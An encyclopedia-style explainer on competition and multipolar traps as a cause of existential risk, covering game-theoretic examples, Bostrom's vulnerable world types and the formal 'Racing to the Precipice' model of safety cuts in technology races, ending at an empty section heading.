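# Competition between many actors as a source of existential risk

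## What existential risk and competition between many actors mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Writers on the subject most often discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence as possible causes. Competition is one explanation for why companies, governments and researchers do things that make such a disaster more likely, even though hardly anyone wants one. When several actors pursue their own interests and no one can enforce limits on all of them, each may gain by taking a risk that falls on everyone and lose by holding back alone. Some writers go further and treat competition as the root cause of all existential risk.

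### Existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they reach and how badly they hurt each one. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide in one country is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They include extinction and other outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a repressive world government that no one could ever remove.

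Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable rather than existential, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. He said the same of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research group at Oxford, recommended the plainer term "extinction risk" for writers who mean only extinction. The philosopher Peter Singer (2024) still used the wider definition two decades after Bostrom, and added that human beings create most of the risks it covers. This matters because competition can only explain dangers that somebody's choices affect.

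A risk in this sense also depends on what people know. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time because the people who ran it had to act on the best estimate they had. Rivals in a race must also act on their best estimates, which may differ.

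### Multipolar situations

A situation is multipolar when it has two or more independent decision-makers, none of which can impose rules on the others. Scholars of international relations often reserve the word for systems of three or more great powers. The opposite of multipolar is unipolar. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) called the extreme unipolar case a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship.

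Whether a situation is multipolar depends on the issue. Two drug companies in one country are rivals, but a regulator has authority over both and can order them to run trials. Two nuclear-armed states have no such authority above them.

### A trap for two companies

Suppose that two companies, A and B, are about to release competing versions of a powerful and possibly dangerous product. Each can test its version fully or cut testing. If they release at the same time, each earns 10. If only one cuts testing, it reaches the market first and takes 6 of the other's earnings. But each untested product also lowers both companies' expected earnings by 3, because it might cause an accident that would discredit the whole industry. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

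| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| **A cuts testing** | 13, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B tests fully, A gets 10 by testing and 10 + 6 − 3 = 13 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 by testing and 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 by cutting. A therefore gains 3 by cutting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut testing and get 4, though both would prefer the 10 they would get if both tested fully.

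Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the harmful choice is best for each player whatever the other does. The outcome in which both companies cut testing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing only its own choice. If A alone went back to full testing, it would fall from 4 to 1. Exchanging promises would not help much, because a company that trusts its rival's promise does best by breaking its own.

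The table so far leaves out everyone who is not a shareholder. Suppose each untested product also imposes an expected loss of 30 on the public. A's decision to cut then creates a total expected loss of 36: 3 for A, 3 for B and 30 for the public. The 33 that falls on B and the public is a risk externality, meaning the part of a danger that falls on people other than the one who creates it. The 6 in sales that A wins from B is not included because it is only a transfer of money between them. With an existential risk, almost all of the danger is an externality. The people who run the company would die along with everyone else, which matters to them, but they bear only a tiny share of the total harm and may accept a small added chance of ruin for a large and likely gain.

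The two companies are in a multipolar trap, a situation in which each actor does best by taking an action that leaves all of them worse off if they all take it. Such a trap requires several actors, a private gain from the risky act, harm that the actors share, and no way to make a binding agreement. Removing any one of these conditions can end the trap, and the lack of a binding agreement is the simplest to remove. Suppose the companies ask the government to impose a fine of 5 on any company that cuts testing.

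| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| **A cuts testing** | 8, 1 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A now does better by testing. If B tests, A gets 10 by testing and 8 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 1 by testing and −1 by cutting. The same is true for B, so both test and neither pays the fine. Before the fine, each gained 3 by cutting instead of testing, so any certain fine above 3 would be enough. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 6.

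Removing any of the other conditions also removes the trap. If early release won only 2 in sales instead of 6, cutting would cost A more than it brought in. If courts made A pay for all 36 of the danger it creates, A would lose 30 by cutting. If one owner held both companies, that owner would gain nothing from sales that moved between them and would lose 6 for each untested product, so it would test both. But even without competition, the owner would have no reason to care about the public's loss of 30 per product. If full testing cost 8 per product, the owner would skip it, saving 8 and losing 6, and leave the public with an expected loss of 60.

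### When competition does good

Most competition does not endanger anyone, and much of it is useful. Two bakers in a small town, for example, face payoffs much like those in the first table. Each can gain customers by undercutting the other, but when both do, they earn less than if they had kept prices high, and the town gets cheaper bread. This prisoner's dilemma benefits the public, which is why governments forbid price-fixing agreements.

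So competition can leave the competitors worse off without being harmful overall. Whether it is harmful depends on who bears the losses. The bakers' lost profits become savings for their customers, who are part of the transaction. In the testing example, the largest losses fall on people who neither buy nor sell the product and have no say in how carefully the companies test it.

A single market can contain both kinds of pressure. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagined an Ethiopian coffee plantation competing with its rivals to survive. It has to keep its coffee good enough for American buyers and its wages high enough for local workers, so the competition benefits both groups. Then the growers discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes coffee drinkers ill. Buyers who do not know about the pesticide cannot bargain over it, and a plantation that refuses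 to use it falls behind. Competition also would not protect a rare bird whose habitat the plantation occupies if neither buyers nor workers cared about the bird.

Rivalry between states can also do good. Bostrom pointed out that when a state adopts a ruinous economic system, it loses ground to its neighbours, some of its people leave, and those who stay can see a better example abroad. A world with a single government would lack these pressures to correct a bad system.

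### Where the idea came from

The reasoning is much older than the worry about extinction. In 1832 William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, asked why cattle on common pastures were so "puny and stunted". According to Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he answered that a herdsman who adds an animal to a full pasture keeps the whole gain but shares the loss with every other herdsman.

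The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He put a herdsman's gain from adding one more animal at nearly +1 and the loss at "only a fraction of −1", because all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Every herdsman reaches the same conclusion and keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting something into a shared resource instead of taking something out. A factory pollutes because its share of the damage from its waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning the waste. Since nobody can fence the air as they can a pasture, Hardin looked to laws and taxes to limit pollution. He called the principle "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and the fine in the second table is an example of it.

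Hardin's historical account is weaker than his logic. According to the archived Wikipedia article *Tragedy of the commons*, critics object that a commons was originally the property of a community, which kept outsiders off it. Hardin's model instead fits a resource that anyone may use without limit. The objection matters little for existential risk, because the atmosphere and the safety of the species are closer to Hardin's open pasture than the historical commons were.

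Three years before Hardin, the economist Mancur Olson challenged the more general assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not do so unless someone coerces them or offers each a separate reward for contributing, even if they all agree about the goal and how to reach it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that this argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson made an exception for small groups, whose members may make some voluntary effort, though usually less than would be best for the group. That exception gives some hope where a few governments or companies control the source of a danger.

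Philosophers now describe Olson's problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* does. Suppose the earlier example had ten companies instead of two, with cutting tests still worth 6 in sales to each company and every untested product still costing each company 3. Each company still gains 3 by cutting tests, whatever the others do. When all ten do so, each ends with 10 − 30 = −20, compared with 4 when there were two companies.

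Bostrom applied this reasoning to the fate of the species in several early essays. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom warned of an arms race in molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical construction of machines at the scale of molecules. Each side would have "dominant incentives" to build more weapons, meaning that, as in the companies' case, building more is best whatever the rival does. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked whether competition alone, without a sudden disaster, might gradually eliminate the kinds of life that people value, and concluded that only a singleton could reliably prevent this. In the later essay on singletons, Bostrom listed arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space among the problems that a world of many independent powers might be unable to solve. Bostrom also conceded there that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with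 it.

Alexander's essay introduced many readers to these ideas and to the phrase "multipolar trap". Its title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god, stands for a civilisation that devours its own people. Alexander found the same pattern in fourteen examples, including arms races, overpopulation, polluted fish farms and scientific publishing. Competitors discover that they can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who do so displace those who refuse, and once everyone has done it, they have lost both the advantage and the thing they valued. The two companies follow this pattern exactly, since they are level at 10 each when they start and still level when they have both dropped to 4.

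Not all of Alexander's cases are prisoner's dilemmas. In one, all citizens of an imaginary country give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because a rule requires them to kill anyone who stops or who fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the arrangement and would stop if the others did, but nobody dares to be first. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Moloch* defines the concept more broadly, as a bad Nash equilibrium that no individual can escape by acting alone. Liv Boeree introduced the subject of her TED talk on competition and AI safety as "Moloch (a.k.a the multipolar trap)".

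Alexander also asked why the world is not already far worse, and named four things that limit the traps: spare resources, physical limits on how far anyone can go, markets and elections that reward those who satisfy other people, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken the first three. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, argued that this was too pessimistic because it assumed people are completely selfish, when 95 percent selfish would be more accurate.

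The companies' numbers give some idea of how much such a correction could achieve. If A cuts testing, it gains 3, B loses 9 and the public loses 30. If A gave other people's losses one-twentieth of the weight of its own, it would count them as 1.95 and still cut. Only a weight above one-thirteenth would change its decision. But if the public stood to lose 300, a weight of one-twentieth would be more than enough to stop A from cutting. A little concern for others therefore has more effect as the danger grows, which should make existential risks easier to avoid than overgrazing, provided that the competitors believe in the danger. A company that thinks an accident impossible will cut testing and reach the market first, however kind its managers are.

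## How to tell whether competition causes a risk

The two companies that cut their testing created a danger that neither wanted. Kristian Rönn claims far more broadly in the book *The Darwinian Trap* that natural selection, working through competition, generates existential risks in general. Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent thinker on the future of civilisation, traces all man-made existential risks to two causes, one of which is rivalry. If Rönn is right, there is little need to ask of each risk separately whether competition causes it.

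### The claim that competition lies behind existential risk

In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, a summary of his book's opening argument, Rönn applies natural selection to any population whose members vary in ways that affect their survival and whose successful traits persist. Mice, companies and countries all fit this description. When one social media platform gains users through endless scrolling, its rivals have to copy the feature, which then becomes standard. Rönn calls a selection pressure that rewards short-sighted harm a "Darwinian demon" or "multipolar trap".

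Rönn derives two arms races from this. In the race for resources, societies that exploit their surroundings ruthlessly grow stronger and displace those that use resources sustainably. Felling a tree took days with a stone axe and takes seconds with a modern harvester. Societies need power to hold on to their resources, so they also race for weapons, which have progressed from axes that could kill one person in a minute to bombs that could kill billions. Rönn thinks that at some point no country can opt out, and expects engineered pandemics and advanced AI to continue the trend. The argument explains why states build such weapons better than it explains why anyone would use them, since a state that ended the world would gain no advantage over its rivals.

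Schmachtenberger's version is narrower. *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, on the website Civilization Emerging, attributes all "human induced" existential risks to two processes. One is rivalry multiplied by rapidly improving technology. The other is that people have built a complicated, fragile world that cannot repair itself and that wears down the living systems it depends on. Rivalry is only part of the explanation even in this account, which does not cover natural dangers such as asteroids.

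In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger also rejects evolutionary models of human society. Lions and gazelles improve at roughly the same pace, because mutations arise in both at similar rates and each species' progress puts pressure on the other. But people can invent a better net much faster than fish can adapt to it. Schmachtenberger attributes the danger to technology upsetting a balance that natural selection had maintained, whereas Rönn attributes it to natural selection itself.

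### Selection also produces cooperation

One of the readers who objected to Rönn's post in the comments pointed out that natural selection also explains cooperation, including the body's defences against cancer and the fact that viruses do not usually kill their hosts. The same reader asked whether "evolution" was only an analogy here, since nobody explains the business cycle by gene frequencies, and cited a paper's argument that intelligent agents who cooperate among themselves may outcompete those who cheat.

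Rönn, in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, accepts that cooperation is everywhere in nature. Complex life, for instance, probably became possible only when membranes sheltered the long strands of RNA that carry useful information from shorter strands that copy themselves faster. But Rönn suspects that cooperation prevailed in such cases by luck. If there were ten billion sealed rooms, each with its own living things, and reckless consumption destroyed a sixth of the surviving rooms in every generation, about one room would be left after 126 generations. Its inhabitants would look back on a long, stable history and conclude that life is safe.

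The thought experiment shows that a record of survival is weak evidence of safety, but not that competition is the danger, because the last room would look the same if meteorites had destroyed the others. Rönn also concedes a good counter-argument: if life is diverse enough, no single destructive mutation can easily kill all of it, and whatever survives will settle into a new balance.

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) address the analogy with a more careful theory in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. Human groups pass on laws and techniques as well as genes, and competition between groups tends to strengthen cooperation inside them. Fierce rivalry between gangs of lobstermen, for example, seems to have made each gang more cooperative. But humanity as a whole has no rival planets to compete with, so the same process cannot produce cooperation on a global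 scale and tends to work against it. Waring and colleagues acknowledge that global rules have emerged anyway, such as the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. They also say there is not yet enough evidence to judge how realistic their worst path is, in which competition between societies keeps intensifying.

Their figures suggest a limit to Rönn's argument. They count about 200 nations, with a generation time of roughly 250 years, and an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. Selection can therefore work quickly on companies, but less than half a generation of nations has passed since nuclear weapons were invented. Governments that build such weapons mostly do so because they have thought about what their rivals might do, and game theory describes that reasoning better than natural selection does.

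### Bad luck or coordination failure

Claims about what causes risks are easier to check one risk at a time than for all risks at once. One way to do this is the coordination test, from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which asks whether the people who took a risk would still have taken it if they had been adequately coordinated. The resulting disaster was at least partly a coordination failure if they would have held back, and bad luck if they would have gone ahead because they believed the benefits outweighed the harms.

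The test belongs to a larger argument about what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", his name for the present state of the world. It has three features:

- **Weak policing.** States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- **Weak global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where states see their vital security at stake.
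- **Varied motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. Bostrom does not claim to know that it is true. His threshold for devastation is also lower than that for existential risk. It would be met by the death of 15 percent of the world's population or by a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

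Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observed that the first two features of a semi-anarchic world mostly describe what it lacks. A lack of global governance may let two states fall into a multipolar trap, while a lack of good policing may leave one person free to use a terrible weapon, even if that person isn't competing with anyone. Some of the dangers in a semi-anarchic world therefore have nothing to do with competition.

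### Bostrom's four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could devastate civilisation into four types. In Type 1 ("easy nukes"), destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to destroy a city, but if more than one person in a million did, that would be thousands of people. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, was sceptical that small groups are becoming more dangerous, and had yet to see a data series showing this for guns, germs or computer hacking.

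Type 2a ("safe first strike") involves a few powerful actors, usually states, that can each cause devastation and have strong incentives to do so. The name comes from an imaginary world in which whichever side launches its nuclear weapons first escapes mostly unharmed. The harm can also be a risk rather than a certainty. Bostrom's real-world example is a race to build superintelligent AI, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks.

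In Type 2b ("worse global warming"), many people each do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half the world to take it. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 percent to tempt them, would help only in the narrow range of cases where the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

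A Type 0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets") requires no bad motives or rivalry. Responsible people use a technology after ordinary checks that miss a hidden danger. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment turns the Earth into "strange matter", although every analysis had put the chance of this close to zero.

Types 2a and 2b depend on ordinary incentives. They become dangerous because most people in the same position would be tempted to do the same thing, whether for money, for convenience or out of fear of an enemy. Type 1 depends on very unusual people, and Type 0 on a mistake.

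### Castle Bravissimo

Bostrom's best illustration of the test is "Castle Bravissimo", an imagined world in which the calculations before the first atomic test were wrong and the test killed everyone. It draws on two real events. Before the first atomic test, scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb under the name Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

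Competition can contribute to a risk that at first looks like pure bad luck. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take ten more years of study. Bostrom thinks the project's leaders would have wanted humanity to wait. But they might have gone ahead, because they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 percent risk.

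Some invented odds illustrate how strong that pressure could be. Suppose the leaders believe there is an even chance that Germany will build and test a bomb within the ten years. If they test now, the risk of ending life on Earth is 1 percent. If they wait, the risk is still 0.5 percent, because the Germans may run the same test, and there is about a 50 percent chance that Hitler will be the only ruler with nuclear weapons. Leaders would therefore test the bomb if they thought a Nazi monopoly was more than about one-hundredth as bad as extinction. If both countries could bind themselves to wait, neither would face either danger during those ten years.

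The same explosion can therefore have different causes:

| What the leaders believe | Why they test | Would they test if coordinated? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is zero | They see no reason to wait | Yes | Bad luck |
| The risk is 1 percent | They think the bomb's benefits to the world justify it | Yes | Bad luck, after a deliberate gamble |
| The risk is 1 percent | They fear that Germany will get there first | No | Competition |

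Fear of a rival can cause a risk even if the fear is mistaken. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and Bostrom notes that this may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for a bomb. Many scientists on the American project had justified their work by the threat from Germany, but they continued after Germany's defeat. The test depends on what the leaders believed and whether they would have done the same thing for another reason.

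The leaders in this story are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would gladly wait if they were sure that Germany would too. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) proposes a stricter test, which requires, among other things, that each actor does better by racing whatever the others do. Dasdan notes that arms races and bank runs may not meet this requirement. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank does best to do the same.

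Dasdan also shows that one reckless player can be enough to make both players race. Suppose a cautious player and a reckless player each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The cautious player gets only 2 by racing alone, but the reckless one gets 4. Whoever holds back alone gets 0. The reckless player does better by racing whatever the cautious one does, so the cautious one has to race too, and both end up with 1. A search only for prisoner's dilemmas would miss this case, but the coordination test would identify it because both players would accept a binding agreement to hold back.

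### Where a risk comes from

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), classify risks by how many people it takes to produce them and what those people know and intend. They distinguish seven origins:

- **Natural:** no people are involved, as with an asteroid.
- **Unseen:** a small group does not know about the danger, as might happen with a new technology.
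- **Accident:** a small group knows that something could go wrong but does not intend it, as when an engineered germ escapes from a laboratory.
- **Malicious:** a small group wants to do widespread damage.
- **Latent:** a large number of people do not know about the harm they are causing. Asbestos is a past example on a smaller scale.
- **Commons:** a large number of people know about the harm and carry on anyway.
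- **Conflict:** a large number of people harm others deliberately, as in a war.

The line between small and large is somewhere around a hundred thousand or a million people. Commons risks always involve a coordination failure. Wars resemble commons risks because there is usually a settlement that would be better for everybody, and most people who fight want the harm only as a means to something else.

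Classifying a risk by these origins doesn't show why people took it. If the bomb's designers know of a 1 percent danger and test anyway, this scheme classes the result as an accident, whether they feared Germany or were merely curious. The coordination test identifies the reason, and combining the two schemes gives four roles that competition can play.

| Role of competition | If the actors coordinated | Bostrom's types | Usual origins | Example |
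|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the risk | They would not run it | 2a, 2b | Conflict, commons, some accidents | A bomb test hurried for fear of Germany |
| Worsens the risk | They would run a smaller one | A mixture of 0 and 2a | Accident, unseen | A useful product with too little testing |
| Only hinders the remedy | The danger would remain, but they would do more about it | 1, and natural dangers outside the scheme | Natural, malicious | An asteroid defence that each country leaves to the others |
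| Plays no part | They would do the same | 0 | Unseen, latent, some natural | A physics experiment with a flaw in its safety analysis |

Third, competition may explain why nobody prevented a risk that it did not create, such as an asteroid impact or a terrorist attack. Protection from a global danger is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and Nielsen points out that markets supply too little of such goods. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that when people do too little to prevent a risk, the neglect is probably a tragedy of the commons, wherever the risk came from. In Bostrom's Type 1, a single state that refused to police a deadly technology could expose all the others.

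A risk can also move from one category to another. Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk for decades, because people did not know that it warmed the climate, and a promise to cooperate would not have helped. Once they knew, it became a commons risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories are still hard to separate where scientists do not fully understand how the climate will respond.

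### Where the test is hard to apply

Bostrom does not define "adequately coordinated", and the answer can depend on who belongs to the group. Suppose two governments agree to stop racing but keep running a risk that falls mainly on other countries. Their coordination has not removed that risk, just as a single owner of both companies in the earlier example might still have skipped testing and put the public at risk. If the group includes everyone on Earth, far more risks count as coordination failures. Bostrom sees some coordination failure even in the physics experiment, because officials who fund particle accelerators may care more about satisfying scientific curiosity than taxpayers do, and nations may build accelerators partly for prestige.

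Coordination can also fail among people who are not competing. Bostrom describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people share a goal but judge the evidence differently. If any one of them can publish a dangerous discovery, the most optimistic will probably do so, even if all the others think it unwise. A vote might have prevented this, so the test detects a coordination failure, but nobody gained an advantage over a rival. The test therefore also needs to check whether anyone went ahead for fear of falling behind or in the hope of getting ahead.

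Most real disasters would have several causes, and competition may be behind some of them but not others. A terrorist who releases a germ is not in a race, but the scientists who published the method may have been racing for credit. A nuclear war that began with a faulty warning would be an accident, but without a rivalry there would have been no missiles ready to launch. Competition is only part of the cause in both cases, and the test gives only a yes or no answer. Estimating how much of the danger would remain without competition requires a model that compares the precautions people take with and without rivals.

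## How a race reduces safety: a formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety a team gives up because it has rivals, and how much danger this creates in different kinds of race. The paper is about artificial intelligence, but the mathematics fits any race in which the winner gains a great deal and may also cause a disaster. In the model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution, because it will win anyway and has no other reason to hurry. All of the danger in the model therefore comes from competition.

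### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams race to build a technology. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for every precaution. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds the technology, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

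A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score. If μ is 10, that point will rarely change the winner, but if μ is 0.1, a team that drops every precaution is certain to beat any rival that takes full precautions.

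Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium. Teams might reach it by each cutting safety a little in response to the others. How far they cut it depends on what they know about each other.

### When no team knows its own strength

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

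Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory, worth s(1 − e) on average, with its own, worth s. The difference is es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

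es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Suppose e = 1 and μ = 2. With two teams, safety is 2/2 = 1 and there is no risk. With five teams, safety is 2/5 and the risk is 60 percent. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous, while the gain from skipping precautions is as large as before. But each still wins one time in five, as it would if they all took full precautions, so the teams are in a multipolar trap.

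### When teams know more

If each team instead knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', then in equilibrium its safety is proportional to its capability, s = kx. Weighing gain against loss as before gives k.

A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Lowering its safety by ε therefore costs it ε(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. In return it overtakes some rivals that are slightly stronger. A rival whose capability is higher by d also takes kd more precautions, so its lead in score is only (1 − k)d. The team can thus overtake anyone within ε/(1 − k) of its own capability. The chance that its strongest rival falls in that narrow band is ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/((1 − k)μⁿ⁻¹), and overtaking that rival is worth es, or ekx. When the gain equals the loss, most of the terms cancel and leave

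ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(en − e + 1).

With two teams and e = 1, k is one-half. A team with capability 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one with capability 1.8 chooses 0.9. Weaker teams choose less safety because they rarely win, and so rarely face the consequences of their carelessness. The stronger team still wins every time. If μ = 2, its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is one-third.

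The strongest of n teams has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is at most en − e + 1. When μ is larger, the most capable teams take full precautions, and the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

Finally, suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. Only the two strongest teams now matter. Call the gap between them Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up holds back as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which means that s is no more than Δ/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without provoking a challenge, so

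s = Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e.

With e = 1 and a gap of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e. If μ is e or more, the chance is that expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

The table applies these formulas to six races.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
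|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

### More teams and more enmity

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column when e = 1 and μ = 2. But when μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the same increase lowers the risk from 3 to 1 percent. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could use this result, because if a team were split in two, each half would have to forget what the other can do. They recommend encouraging teams to merge.

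In later models, more competitors generally bring more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms makes them put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), extra laboratories make each one race harder if they do not add to the industry's danger at a given pace. If every laboratory brings its own danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

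Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout the 2013 model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest achieving it through joint projects, shared discoveries and agreement on common aims. But it doesn't remove all of the risk. With two teams and μ = 2, when each team knows only its own capability, the risk approaches 8 percent as enmity disappears. A weak team still takes fewer precautions because, if it took more, it would lose to an even weaker and less careful team.

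### Whether rivals should know each other's strength

The most surprising result of the 2013 paper is that knowledge can increase the risk. Teams are safest when they know no team's capability. In most of the races in the table, they are least safe when they know every team's capability, because two teams that discover they are nearly level will both take fewer precautions. The exception is the race with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, where knowing every team's capability reduces the risk from 56 to 42 percent because a team that can see it is far behind stops trying to catch up.

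In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies that sell advanced AI systems are no longer in that position, because they can test each other's products, though not always the stronger systems a rival keeps for its own use.

The argument for secrecy also depends on the best score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of half a point wins 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and 99 percent of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the result is the 2013 model.

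More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to be worthwhile. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, open knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. Below that, open knowledge was safer. As decisiveness fell, closely matched states no longer had much to gain from cutting corners, while a state that privately knew it was weak was slower to become more careful. Complete ignorance was never riskier than private knowledge.

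Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States did not know how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had and believed it was far behind, so it hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. The case fits the theory only up to that point, because by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 and had built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead.

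Secrecy looks worse still if competitors can change course during the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed, with danger starting when the leader's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Each firm may hold back as long as it can see the other doing so. If new capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm that stops holding back can build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

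Gan considers an even more open race, in which every laboratory publishes its discoveries at once. No laboratory can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete. Still, the result suggests that although learning a rival is close behind can provoke a race, receiving everything the rival has discovered removes the reason for one. The advice to keep capabilities secret is the least reliable lesson of the 2013 model, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

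### When the loser can also cause a disaster

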